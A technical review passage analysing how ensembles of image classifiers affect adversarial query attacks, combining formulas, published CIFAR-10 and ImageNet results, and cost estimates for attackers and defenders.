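The bottom row follows from the formula because the factor approaches $1/\sqrt\rho$ as $M$ grows. At a cosine of 0.5, five members provide about 70% of the gain of an infinitely large ensemble.

*Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness* (Wu, Chow and colleagues, 2023) derives the same expression for ensemble vulnerability, defined as the largest change in loss that an attacker can cause within the perturbation limit. This vulnerability shrinks with $1/\sqrt M$ for independent members and not at all for duplicates. One step in the proof is doubtful. It assumes that the average gradient with respect to the image is zero because training has converged, but convergence only makes the gradient with respect to the weights vanish. The derivation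 above does not need this step because it uses cosines instead of correlations.

Wu and colleagues built adversarial images against a single object detector and then showed them to an ensemble of three detectors that included it, so their experiments do not test the formula against query attacks. With image changes limited to 8/255, an attack designed to make the detector mislabel objects reduced its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for detection, from 73% to 1%. The ensemble's score fell from 86% to 66%. An attacker who could query the ensemble would have searched for changes that work on all three detectors together.

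### Further away but still within reach

The increase in distance is often small compared with the perturbation limit. If a single model's boundary is 0.1 away in l2 and the limit is 0.5, an ensemble needs 25 members with gradients at right angles to multiply the distance by five, and that only moves the boundary to the limit. If the cosine between the members' gradients is 0.02, it needs 49. At a cosine of 0.04 or more, no number of members is enough, because the multiplier always stays below $1/\sqrt{0.04} = 5$. It is therefore unsurprising that strong attacks defeated the fixed ensemble of encrypted classifiers.

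However, a greater distance can cost the attacker queries even when the boundary stays within the limit. An estimate from $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions has a typical cosine of $\sqrt{n/d}$ with the true gradient. An attacker who takes one step of length $\varepsilon$ along that estimate lowers a linear margin by $\varepsilon\|\bar g\|\sqrt{n/d}$, and this has to be at least $m$. Writing $D$ for the distance to the boundary, the attacker needs

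$$n \ge d\left(\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

The distance is squared, so the ensemble multiplies the number of directions by $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$. For a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values, the same limit of 0.5, and two queries per direction as in NES, this gives:

| Target | Distance | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0.100 | 246 |
| Five members, cosine 0.5 | 0.129 | 410 |
| Five members, cosine 0 | 0.224 | 1,229 |
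| 25 members, cosine 0 | 0.500 | 6,144 |

With a budget of 500 queries, this attacker would fool the single classifier and the five similar members but not the five with gradients at right angles, even though their boundary is less than halfway to the perturbation limit. The absolute numbers matter little, since real attacks take many steps and reuse what they have learned. But the example shows how an ensemble could make an attack need several times as many queries without removing any adversarial examples.

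### Where the formula overstates the gain

*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which rates ensembles by how much their members' gradients differ, states the linearity assumption that such arguments need. The assumption is that, for most images and small changes, confidence in the correct class falls exactly when the change goes against the gradient. The distance formula also requires the margin to keep falling at the same rate all the way to the boundary.

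Equal margins are another strong assumption. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) notes that margins have no natural scale. Multiplying a network's logits by ten makes its margin and gradient ten times larger but leaves its labels and its distance to the boundary unchanged. However, that network then dominates an average of logits. If two members are each at distance 1 from the boundary and their gradients are at right angles, their average is at distance 1.41 when their logits are on the same scale, but only 1.09 when one member's logits are ten times larger.

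Members can also differ in how far their decision boundaries are from the input. If every margin is positive and linear, the ensemble's boundary is at least as far away as the nearest member's, but it can be closer than the farthest member's. Adding a weak classifier to a strong one may therefore make the ensemble easier to attack than the strong classifier alone.

The formula is for l2 distance, but most of the experiments use l-infinity. Under an l-infinity limit, the distance is the margin divided by the sum of the absolute slopes, $m/\|\bar g\|_1$. If the slopes are spread over the whole image and roughly normally distributed, the l1 and l2 norms of the gradient shrink in proportion and the factor carries over. But if two members each react to a different half of the pixels, their gradients are at right angles. The l2 distance then grows by a factor of 1.41, while the l-infinity distance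 stays the same because the attacker can change both halves by the full $\varepsilon$ at the same time.

### Curvature and distance

The smoothness argument for ensembles concerns surfaces that are not linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, study a two-class classifier that errs once its loss reaches a threshold. Let $c$ be the gap between the current loss and the threshold, $g$ the gradient of the loss, and $\nu$ its curvature in the direction where it bends upwards most, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is close to quadratic around the image, the smallest l2 change $r$ that fools the classifier satisfies

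$$\|r\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

If $c$ and $\|g\|$ are both 1 and the loss has no curvature, the boundary is at distance 1. With a curvature of 4, the guaranteed distance is only 0.5, because the loss can get steeper on the way to the threshold.

If averaging halves the slope, the distance doubles on a linear surface, but with a curvature of 4 the guaranteed distance rises only from 0.5 to 0.59. The linear formula therefore overstates the gain on a curved surface. If averaging also halves the curvature, the guaranteed distance rises to 0.78, which recovers part of the difference.

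With the negative margin as the loss, $\nu$ follows the same rule as the bound $L$ in the previous section, so the ensemble's $\nu$ is at most the average of its members' values. We cannot tell from this rule how large the reduction is for real networks.

There is good evidence that low curvature protects a network from attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on curvature. Under a white-box attack with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 36.3%, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training and 43.7% for adversarial training. The penalty also reduced clean accuracy from 94.9% to 81.2%. The experiment lowered curvature through training, so it does not show that averaging ordinary networks lowers it enough to protect the ensemble.

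The same paper helps to reconcile this argument with the sceptics' claim that a smooth surface is easier to search. It compares an ordinary ResNet-18 with the same network after further training on adversarial examples, which made its loss much less curved. The attacks had an l-infinity limit of 4/255:

| | Accuracy after a one-step attack | Accuracy after a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 38.0% | 0.2% |
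| After further training | 61.0% | 56.9% |

Against the flatter network, the crude attack did almost as well as the elaborate one, so a good direction was easy to find. But both attacks did worse than they did against the ordinary network, because here the greater distance outweighed the easier search. For an ensemble, either effect could be larger.

### Results with 500 queries

Zimmer and Karame (AAAI 2026) provide the most direct test. They ran Square Attack against single ResNet-18 networks and against deep ensembles of three, five or seven, whose members were all trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The attack had 500 queries per image and an l-infinity limit of 8/255.

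At a learning rate of 0.1, their default for the size of each training step, robust accuracy was 0.26 for one network and 0.37, 0.40 and 0.40 for the ensembles. In other words, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 60% with five or seven members. Better accuracy on unaltered images does not explain this, since clean accuracy was between 0.95 and 0.96 throughout. (Transfer attacks fooled both the single network and the ensembles on practically every image at this learning rate.)

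Zimmer and Karame repeated the experiment at 15 learning rates. These are five of them:

| Learning rate | One network | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Every ensemble beat the single network at every learning rate, by between 4 and 20 percentage points. Averaged over all 15 learning rates, the gain was 11 points with three members, 13 with five and 14 with seven, so most of the benefit comes from the first few members.

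The extended version of the study also varies the momentum, the batch size and the weight decay, three other training settings. Each of these series includes the default configuration, so the same comparison appears four times:

| Series | One network | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Momentum | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Batch size | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
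| Weight decay | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The single network's result varies by 8 points although the training settings are the same. That is more than expected from chance in the choice of 1,000 images, which has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The single network and the ensembles all score higher in the batch-size series, so some difference in the runs or the test images probably affected all of them. The gain from five members is much steadier, at 11 to 14 points. Ensembles beat the single network in all 46 entries across the four series, by 3 to 22 points. The direction of the effect is about as clear as one study can make it, but small differences, such as the one between five and seven members, could easily be noise.

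### Smoothness or different directions?

Zimmer and Karame attribute the gain to smoothing. They use a simplified form of the curvature bound to argue that smoother models require larger changes, and suggest that an ensemble of varied, less smooth networks has a smoother loss than its members. Some of their data fit this. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, they found that networks trained with lower learning rates had more strongly curved losses, and these networks gained most from being combined. With seven members, the average gain was 17 points at the five lowest learning rates and 13 at the five highest.

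But they measured curvature only across learning rates and did not compare ensembles with single networks. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) does find that ensembling smooths the loss, with a variance that falls in inverse proportion to the number of members. That result applies to small changes to the weights, which a query attacker cannot make, not to the image.

Differences in gradient direction could explain the pattern equally well. Zimmer and Karame also compared the gradients of one network trained at a learning rate of 0.1 with those of networks trained at other rates. The median cosine was about 0.25 at the higher rates and approached zero at the lowest. If the gradients within an ensemble differ by similar amounts, the linear formula also predicts the largest gains at low learning rates. At a cosine of 0.25, it predicts that distance grows by factors of 1.41, 1.58 and 1.67 for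 three, five and seven members, levelling off much as robust accuracy does. This is only a resemblance, since distance and robust accuracy are different quantities. The fit is worse at the lowest rates, where a cosine near zero predicts steady growth from three members to seven, but robust accuracy at a rate of 0.0001 rose only from 0.26 to 0.28. Measuring the ensembles' curvature and the cosines between their members' gradients would help to distinguish the two explanations.

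The study's other ensembles add to the puzzle. In these, each member trained on its own share of the images, with no overlap. The shares were either random or uneven, with different proportions of the ten classes. The results at a learning rate of 0.1, with clean accuracy in brackets, were:

| Training images | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images for every member | 0.37 (0.95) | 0.40 (0.96) | 0.40 (0.96) |
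| Separate random shares | 0.48 (0.92) | 0.45 (0.89) | 0.41 (0.86) |
| Separate uneven shares | 0.42 (0.90) | 0.48 (0.88) | 0.41 (0.84) |

Three members trained on random shares of the data did much better than three trained on all of it. Zimmer and Karame's definition of robust accuracy also counts wrong labels that stay the same, which raises the scores of less accurate classifiers. Even if all 8% of the images that the random-share ensemble got wrong had kept their labels, excluding them would leave its robust accuracy at 0.40, against at most 0.37 for the ensemble trained on all the data. With seven members, the advantage disappeared and clean accuracy was about ten points lower. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the ensembles with separate shares did worse than those with all the data, at 0.16 to 0.22 against 0.26 to 0.28.

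Zimmer and Karame suggest that training on the full dataset makes the loss smoother. If only smoothness mattered, the full-data ensembles should have been harder to attack at the default learning rate too. Less similar gradients would explain why they were not. However, the only single network in the comparison was trained on all the images, so it remains possible that a smaller training set alone makes a network harder to attack.

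### Compared with adversarial training

Zimmer and Karame also searched for training settings that resist both transfer and query attacks, and compared the best ones with established defences. Adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 0.68, against 0.46 for the tuned seven-member ensemble. Their table lists adversarial training as +0.22, which is its result minus the ensemble's. The paper's text confirms this reading, as it reports an average advantage of 21 points for adversarial training. Adding back the differences for the other tuned models also gives 0.68 each time, so the comparison was apparently with the same adversarially trained model throughout.

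| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, query attack |
|---|---|---|
| One network, tuned | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Seven members, tuned | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Adversarial training | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Going from one tuned network to seven added 16 points, while adversarial training scored 38 points above the single network. The ensemble kept slightly more clean accuracy than adversarial training, but it does not clearly need less computation. Adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model, according to Zimmer and Karame, though the owner does it only once. An ensemble of seven needs seven training runs and then seven times the computation for every query, including those from ordinary users.

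### What the experiment leaves open

The comparison between ensembles and single networks covers one architecture and one dataset. Zimmer and Karame also report results for a smaller network, MobileNetV2, but only in a five-member ensemble with uneven shares, and they give no single-network result for comparison. Their ImageNet results are for single networks only. Every member in the main experiment has the same convolutional design, and an ensemble with mixed designs might gain more.

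They also used only one query attack. An ensemble could slow random search either more or less than it slows Bandits. A hybrid attack could need far fewer queries against both targets.

The most serious limitation is Zimmer and Karame's small budget of 500 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed Square Attack 10,000 queries in some of their tests and 20,000 in others. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021), a paper on a defence, used 5,000 for CIFAR-10 at the same limit of 8/255.

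In the white-box test by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 0.0% on the same dataset at the same limit, so practically every image had an adversarial example within that limit. The 26% of images that survived Square Attack on Zimmer and Karame's single network therefore probably survived because 500 queries were too few to find one. The same may be true of the 40% that survived on the ensembles. Zimmer and Karame's result is good evidence that averaging makes Square Attack slower, but it doesn't show whether those images would survive 5,000 queries.

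## Whether the gain lasts when the attacker has more queries

An image can survive a query attack because every image within the perturbation limit gets the same label, or because the attacker ran out of queries before finding one that gets a different label. Robust accuracy includes both cases, but only images in the first case survive an attacker with enough queries.

### What survival shows

Let $R^*$ be the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have no adversarial example within the limit. Let $R(Q)$ be the robust accuracy after an attack with a budget of $Q$ queries. Each success produces an actual image that anyone can check, so the attack never marks a safe image as broken. A failure proves nothing. For a budget $Q_1$ and a larger one $Q_2$, this gives

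$$R^* \le R(Q_2) \le R(Q_1)$$

The second inequality holds because an attacker with more queries can spend the first $Q_1$ exactly as before and keep whatever they find. With Square Attack, a longer run doesn't start the same way as a short one, because the squares shrink on a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run. In the schedule of Andriushchenko and colleagues, a run planned for 500 queries makes its eighth and last halving at query 400, while one planned for 10,000 has made only three by query 500. The long run could fail on an image where the short one would have succeeded, so a careful attacker does the short run first.

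An evaluation can greatly overstate a defence's robustness. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a defence that averages a network's outputs over random points around the image. On ImageNet, at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, its accuracy was 76.1% under projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, but 0.4% under Square Attack.

The query attack can also be the weaker test. Zheng and colleagues describe images on which PGD succeeds but NES needs far more queries or fails, because NES has to estimate the gradient that PGD computes. In their plots of the decision boundaries around individual images, the images that needed the most queries were far from any boundary. This fits the earlier point that an ensemble can slow an attack by moving the boundary farther from the image, even if the boundary stays within the perturbation limit.

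### The images that survived 500 queries

Zimmer and Karame also ran a transfer attack on the networks they had tested with Square Attack, and it helps to separate the two kinds of survival. The attacker built adversarial examples on ten surrogate models of various designs, using a method called the Common Weakness attack, and sent no search queries to the target. The limit was again 8/255. At the default learning rate of 0.1, robust accuracy was:

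| | One network | 3 members | 5 members | 7 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Square Attack, 500 queries | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A value of 0.00 means that fewer than 5 in 1,000 images kept their label, whereas about 400 in 1,000 kept theirs under Square Attack on the five-member ensemble. If both attacks used the same images, at least 395 of those 400 had an adversarial example within the limit. Zimmer and Karame may have drawn a separate sample for each attack, but even allowing for sampling error, only about 1% of all test images could plausibly lack such an example. That would still leave around 390 of the 400 with one.

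So $R^*$ is close to zero for these ensembles, as it is for the single network. The 14-point gain from using five members comes from images on which the attacker needed more than 500 queries.

This argument does not cover every ensemble in the study. With seven members at the lowest learning rate, 0.0001, robust accuracy was 0.52 under the transfer attack and 0.28 under Square Attack, so up to 28% of the images may have no adversarial example within the limit. The argument also does not cover most of the ensembles whose members trained on separate shares of the data. With seven members trained on random shares at the default learning rate, robust accuracy was 0.63 under the transfer attack and 0.41 under Square Attack. But neither a failed transfer attack nor a failed query attack proves that an ensemble is safe, and a stronger attack on these ensembles might well succeed.

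In a hybrid attack, an attacker who sent the transferred images as opening queries would have fooled the default ensembles on more than 99% of images with one query each. The extra queries needed against an ensemble therefore hardly matter when the attacker has good surrogates. The surrogates here presumably learned from the same public training images as the target, and someone attacking a private service might not have such data.

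### How fast single networks fall

Andriushchenko and colleagues call 10,000 queries per image standard, and Zheng and colleagues count an untargeted decision-based attack as failed if it hasn't succeeded within that number. Dong and colleagues allow score-based attacks 20,000 queries.

With 10,000 queries, Square Attack fooled ordinary ImageNet networks on nearly every image under the l-infinity limit. The query counts cover successful attacks only:

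| Limit | Network | Attacks that failed | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.05 | Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| l-infinity, 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| l-infinity, 0.05 | VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |
| l2, 5 | Inception v3 | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 |
| l2, 5 | ResNet-50 | 0.7% | 616 | 170 |
| l2, 5 | VGG-16 | 0.8% | 377 | 109 |

A median of 1 means that the attack's initial striped pattern was enough for at least half of the images. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of images take hundreds or thousands of queries. How robust a network looks at a budget of 500 queries depends on these images.

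The perturbation limit strongly affects these counts. A limit of 0.05 is nearly 13/255, well above the 8/255 that Zimmer and Karame used. Their single ImageNet network, trained at the default learning rate, kept 34% of its labels after 500 queries. For ResNet-50 at 0.05, the mean was 73 queries, so at most 15% of images can have needed 500 or more, since a larger share alone would push the mean above 73. Zheng and colleagues measured the limit's effect directly and found that Square Attack's success rate against ResNet-50 rose from 31% at 1/255 to 100% at 32/255.

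A small query budget can make a classifier look safer against targeted attacks than it is. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Square Attack a budget of 100,000 queries to make Inception v3 return a randomly chosen wrong label at the 0.05 limit. It succeeded on every image, with a median of 2,859 queries. After 500 queries, more than half of the images would still have looked safe, although this was a single undefended network.

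### The nearest evidence at 20,000 queries

None of the studies discussed so far follows a single network and a plain fixed ensemble of such networks through thousands of queries. The closest comparison comes from Dong and colleagues, who attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers at a limit of 8/255 with up to 20,000 queries per image. Their ensemble, ADP, is not undefended, because its makers trained it for diversity among the members. They used three score-based attacks. SPSA estimates gradients from random samples, much as NES does. NATTACK instead learns a probability distribution around the image from which a random draw is likely to be adversarial. The accuracies that remained were:

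| | Unaltered images | NES | SPSA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network (ResNet-56) | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP ensemble | 94.1% | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| One adversarially trained network | 87.3% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 48.6% |

The ensemble kept some accuracy, while the ordinary network kept none. But the three attacks had the same budget and the same target, so only the lowest figure, 2.4%, is a useful estimate of how many images are safe. Testing the ensemble with NES alone would have overstated its robustness by a factor of at least five.

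The adversarially trained network, by contrast, kept 48.6% accuracy under NATTACK and 48.3% under an iterative white-box attack. Its accuracy seems to level off well above zero, at a point where even knowing the exact gradient hardly helps the attacker.

Dong and colleagues also report the median size of the smallest change that fooled each model. Against NATTACK, it was 0.002 for ResNet-56 and 0.005 for the ADP ensemble, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with such coarse rounding, the ensemble's boundary was roughly twice as far away or more, as expected from the linear argument for ensembles. But 0.005 is still only about a sixth of the 0.031 limit on the size of the change.

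How this result applies to a plain ensemble is a matter of judgement. Training for diversity should make an ensemble harder to attack, so a plain ensemble should do no better than 2.4%. However, Dong and colleagues took their models from published code, and differences in network design may explain part of the gap between ADP and ResNet-56. A plain ensemble is unlikely to withstand 20,000 queries at this limit, but a direct test would be easy to run and more convincing than this inference.

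### The same delay at different budgets

Some arithmetic shows what the missing curve might look like. Suppose the ensemble multiplies the number of queries that every image needs by the same factor. Suppose also that the logarithm of the number of queries per image follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2. That spread roughly fits the ratio of mean to median for Inception v3 and ResNet-50 in the l-infinity tests above. Finally, set the two curves to match Zimmer and Karame's results at 500 queries, 26% for one network and 40% for five members. The rest follows:

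| Queries | One network | Five members | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 71% | 15 points |
| 500 | 26% | 40% | 14 points |
| 2,000 | 9% | 17% | 8 points |
| 5,000 | 4% | 8% | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 2% | 4% | 2 points |
| 20,000 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |

Only the row for 500 queries contains measurements. At every budget, the ensemble takes about 2.2 times as many queries to attack as the single network, with medians of 301 and 138. The difference in robust accuracy still shrinks from 15 points to 1 as the budget grows, because the attack eventually succeeds on most images for both targets. Under these assumptions, Zimmer and Karame happened to test close to the budget at which the ensemble's advantage is largest.

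The shape of the curve is a guess, and other shapes would give different numbers. If every query had the same fixed chance of success, the factor would be about 1.5 and the difference would already be down to 2 points at 2,000 queries. With a longer-tailed curve, the difference would last longer. The calculation also assumes that the attack eventually succeeds on every image, which the transfer results support for these ensembles.

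A factor of 1.5 to 2.2 is at least consistent with the earlier linear model of a single estimated gradient step. For five members, that model gives a factor of 1.67 if the cosine similarity between their gradients is 0.5, and 2.5 if it is 0.25.

### What each side pays

The defender pays for all $M$ networks on every input, whereas the attacker pays only for the additional queries, and only for the images they choose to attack. In the linear model, the number of queries grows by $M/(1+(M-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the members' gradients:

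| Members | Defender's computation per input | Attacker's queries, cosine 0 | Cosine 0.25 | Cosine 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ×3 | ×3 | ×2.0 | ×1.5 |
| 5 | ×5 | ×5 | ×2.5 | ×1.7 |
| 7 | ×7 | ×7 | ×2.8 | ×1.8 |
| 25 | ×25 | ×25 | ×3.6 | ×1.9 |

The attacker's factor matches the defender's only if the gradients are at right angles. If they are at all alike, it has a ceiling of $1/\rho$, while the defender's costs keep rising with every member. (Gradients that partly oppose one another would do better than the table, but separately trained networks have little reason to produce them.)

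The defender also has to run the ensemble on the attacker's queries. If fooling a five-network ensemble on one image takes 2.2 times as many queries as fooling a single network, the service does 11 times as much computation per successful attack, because each query runs all five networks.

Suppose the service charges one dollar per thousand queries. At the medians calculated above, the cost of a typical attack rises from about 14 cents to 30 cents. If the operator passed on the full cost of the ensemble and charged five dollars per thousand, the attack would cost about $1.50, but every honest customer would also pay five times as much.

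These limits are no reason to drop an ensemble that the operator already runs for its accuracy, since it delays attacks without extra computation. Running an ensemble for security alone seems a poor use of computation, and there are alternatives. Zheng and colleagues found that two larger and more modern single networks, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, generally took more queries per unit of success to attack than a single ResNet-50.

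### When a delay is worth having

Forcing an attacker to make more queries protects an image if something, such as a hard cap on queries, stops the attack before it succeeds. In measured results with a cap of 500, the five-member ensemble saves 14 images in every 100 that the single network would have lost. With a cap of 10,000, it might save two. A rate limit without a cap only delays the attacker. At 100 queries a day, the typical attack in the calculation above would take just over three days against the ensemble instead of a day and a half against the single network, and an attacker with several accounts could shorten both times.

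Detection can turn a modest delay into a larger benefit. Suppose each query has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing the attacker. An attack of 138 queries goes unnoticed half of the time, and one of 301 queries only 22% of the time. But this works only when the chance of detection per query is in a middle range. At 5%, the monitor also catches nearly every attack on the single network. At 0.01%, both attacks almost always go unnoticed. Real monitors such as Blacklight do not treat queries as independent, so these numbers are only illustrative.

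Whether the gain lasts also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who has to get one particular image past the classifier may need thousands of queries if that image is a hard one. An attacker who has many images and can use any of them can give up on each after 100 queries and try the next. By the same rough calculation, this attacker would need between three and four images on average to fool the ensemble once, compared with two or three for the single network.

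## Whether returning only labels changes the result

Returning labels without scores makes query attacks harder. Almost every image close to the original gets the same label, so the attacker learns almost nothing from small changes to it. Labels are informative only at the decision boundary, where a tiny change can switch the label. Decision-based attacks therefore move along the boundary towards the original, staying on the misclassified side. They succeed once the remaining distance is below the perturbation limit.

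A fixed ensemble is a single deterministic function to the attacker, so the attacks below run on it unmodified. Combining members can only change the location and shape of its decision boundary.

### Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first attack of this kind that worked on ImageNet networks. For an attacker who will accept any wrong label, the steps are:

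1. Draw random pixel values until the classifier gives the resulting noise a label other than the original image's.
2. Take a random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original image the same, and query the result.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if its label is wrong. Otherwise go back to the last one.
5. Adjust the step sizes and repeat. Along a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary. The attack has converged when the steps towards the original shrink to nothing.

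An ensemble averages its members' scores to produce the label in steps 1 to 4, so the attack can keep a step even if some members would have labelled the image correctly. In step 5, a flatter boundary allows longer steps.

On ResNet-50, Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image before it converged, although Brendel and colleagues point out that it needs far fewer to fool the model with a change to the image that people can't see. They also fooled two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognise brands and celebrities, using only the top name each model returned.

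### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack gets little information from a rejected step. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses rejected steps to estimate the direction of the boundary.

The attacker first finds the boundary by binary search. They take the line between the original image and the current wrongly labelled one, query the midpoint, and keep whichever half still has a correct label at one end and a wrong label at the other. At the l2 precision that Chen and colleagues recommend, this takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. Binary search needs only two ends with different labels and an answer that does not change when the attacker repeats a query. A fixed ensemble of any size satisfies both conditions. (An ensemble that picks its members at random fails the second.)

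Next the attacker queries $n$ random points at a small distance $\delta$ from the boundary point $x$. Let $\phi$ be $+1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is correct. Apart from a correction for points that fall unevenly on the two sides, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x+\delta u_i)\,u_i$$

where each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1. It points towards the wrongly labelled side. Finally, the attacker steps that way, halving the step until the label is wrong, and the next round begins with another binary search towards the original. The number of random points starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number, so a budget of 500 queries pays for about three rounds.

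Labels give a surprisingly good estimate. A label shows which side of the boundary a point is on but not how far away it is. A random direction of length 1 has an average component of $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$ along the true gradient, ignoring its sign. Once the labels have fixed the signs, $n$ such components add up to $n\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, while the whole sum has a length of about $\sqrt n$. The cosine with the true gradient is therefore

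$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi d}}$$

as long as $n$ is much smaller than $d$. For 100 directions on a CIFAR-10 image this is 0.14, compared with 0.18 from exact scores. An attacker needs 57% more directions to make up the difference, but pays for one query per direction where NES pays for two. Most of the extra cost of label-only access comes from finding the boundary again in every round.

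This formula does not include the number of members either. An ensemble also loses the small advantage it can get from rounded scores, because the label switches at the boundary however gentle the score's slope is.

Curvature still matters. Chen and colleagues prove that, before sampling error, the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient $g$ is at least

$$1 - \frac{9}{8}\left(\frac{L\,\delta\, d}{\|g\|}\right)^2$$

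where $L$ is again the bound on curvature. They set $\delta$ to the current distance from the original image, $D$, divided by $d$, so the term in brackets becomes $LD/\|g\|$. This is the familiar ratio of curvature to slope, multiplied by the distance, which averaging tends to increase.

### RayS

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest, without estimating gradients. It considers only directions that raise or lower every colour value by the same amount. This suits the l-infinity limit, since strong white-box attacks mostly change each value by the full amount permitted.

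The attacker starts with the direction that raises every value and records the distance to the boundary. They then reverse the sign of one block of values and query the image at the shortest distance found so far. If the label is still correct, the new direction is no better and the attacker drops it after a single query. If the label is wrong, a binary search finds the new, shorter distance. The blocks start at the size of the whole image and halve at each stage. The first eight stages take 255 checks and reach blocks of 24 values on a CIFAR-10 image. *ADBA* (2024) uses even fewer queries by comparing two directions at the same distance, without locating either boundary exactly.

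With two classes, and if each member's label changes only once along a given direction, the ensemble's boundary in that direction is no farther away than the farthest member's. An ensemble's gain against RayS therefore comes from the attack having to compromise between the members' best directions, as in the linear model.

### What a more distant boundary costs

Chen and colleagues measured how close HopSkipJump gets to the original image for a given number of queries. The second column of this table shows their median l-infinity distances for an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10. The other two columns are hypothetical and show those distances multiplied by 1.29 and 1.58, the linear model's factors for five members. The usual limit on l-infinity distance is 8/255, or about 0.031.

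| Queries | One network, measured | Five members, cosine 0.5 | Five members, cosine 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 5,000 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.013 |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

At 1,000 queries, the ensemble could keep the median image safe if its members' gradients differ enough. At 5,000 queries, it could not, even if they do. From the first row to the second, the number of queries rises fivefold and the distance for one network falls by a factor of 2.9. At that rate, the attacker can offset the ensemble's greater distance with about 1.5 to 2 times as many queries. For score-based attacks, the estimated multiple was 1.5 to 2.2, so by this rough estimate hiding the scores makes little difference to the ensemble's relative advantage.

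Returning only labels does not greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs in absolute terms. With 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump fooled the network on about 70% of the images using perturbations within 8/255. Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries for the same success rate.

These columns don't account for changes in the boundary's shape. Zheng and colleagues attribute the resistance of ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 to smoother decision boundaries, and describe those of ResNet-50 and VGG-19 as more fragmented. If averaging smooths a boundary by removing small pockets of wrong labels near the image, it could help the defender in the same way. But a binary search often misses such pockets. Suppose a network mislabels the images between 0.30 and 0.35 of the way along a line from the original image, and then everything beyond 0.90. The search queries the midpoint at 0.50, gets a correct label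 and continues only in the farther half, so removing the pocket would not hinder this attacker.

### Majority voting hides the slope

Voting changes what a score-based attacker can learn far more than averaging does. Take three members, two classes and a line from the original image at $t=0$ to the perturbation limit at $t=1$. Suppose the members' margins are

$$m_A = 0.35 - t \qquad m_B = 0.60 - t \qquad m_C = 0.80 - t$$

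The average margin is about $0.583-t$. The vote margin is the share of votes for the correct class minus the share for the other:

| Position $t$ | Average margin | Votes for the correct class | Vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.38 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.18 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.55 | 0.03 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | −0.12 | 1 of 3 | −0.33 |
| 0.90 | −0.32 | 0 of 3 | −1 |

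An attacker who probes 0.01 to either side of the image gets a slope of −1 from the average margin anywhere on the line. The vote margin gives a slope of zero unless the two probes fall on either side of 0.35, 0.60 or 0.80, which happens on only 6% of the line. But the label of the vote changes at 0.60, only slightly farther away than 0.583, where the label of the average changes. A binary search that starts with a correct label at 0 and a wrong one at 1 finds an adversarial example at 0.602 after seven queries.

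This is gradient masking, since the adversarial example is well within the limit.

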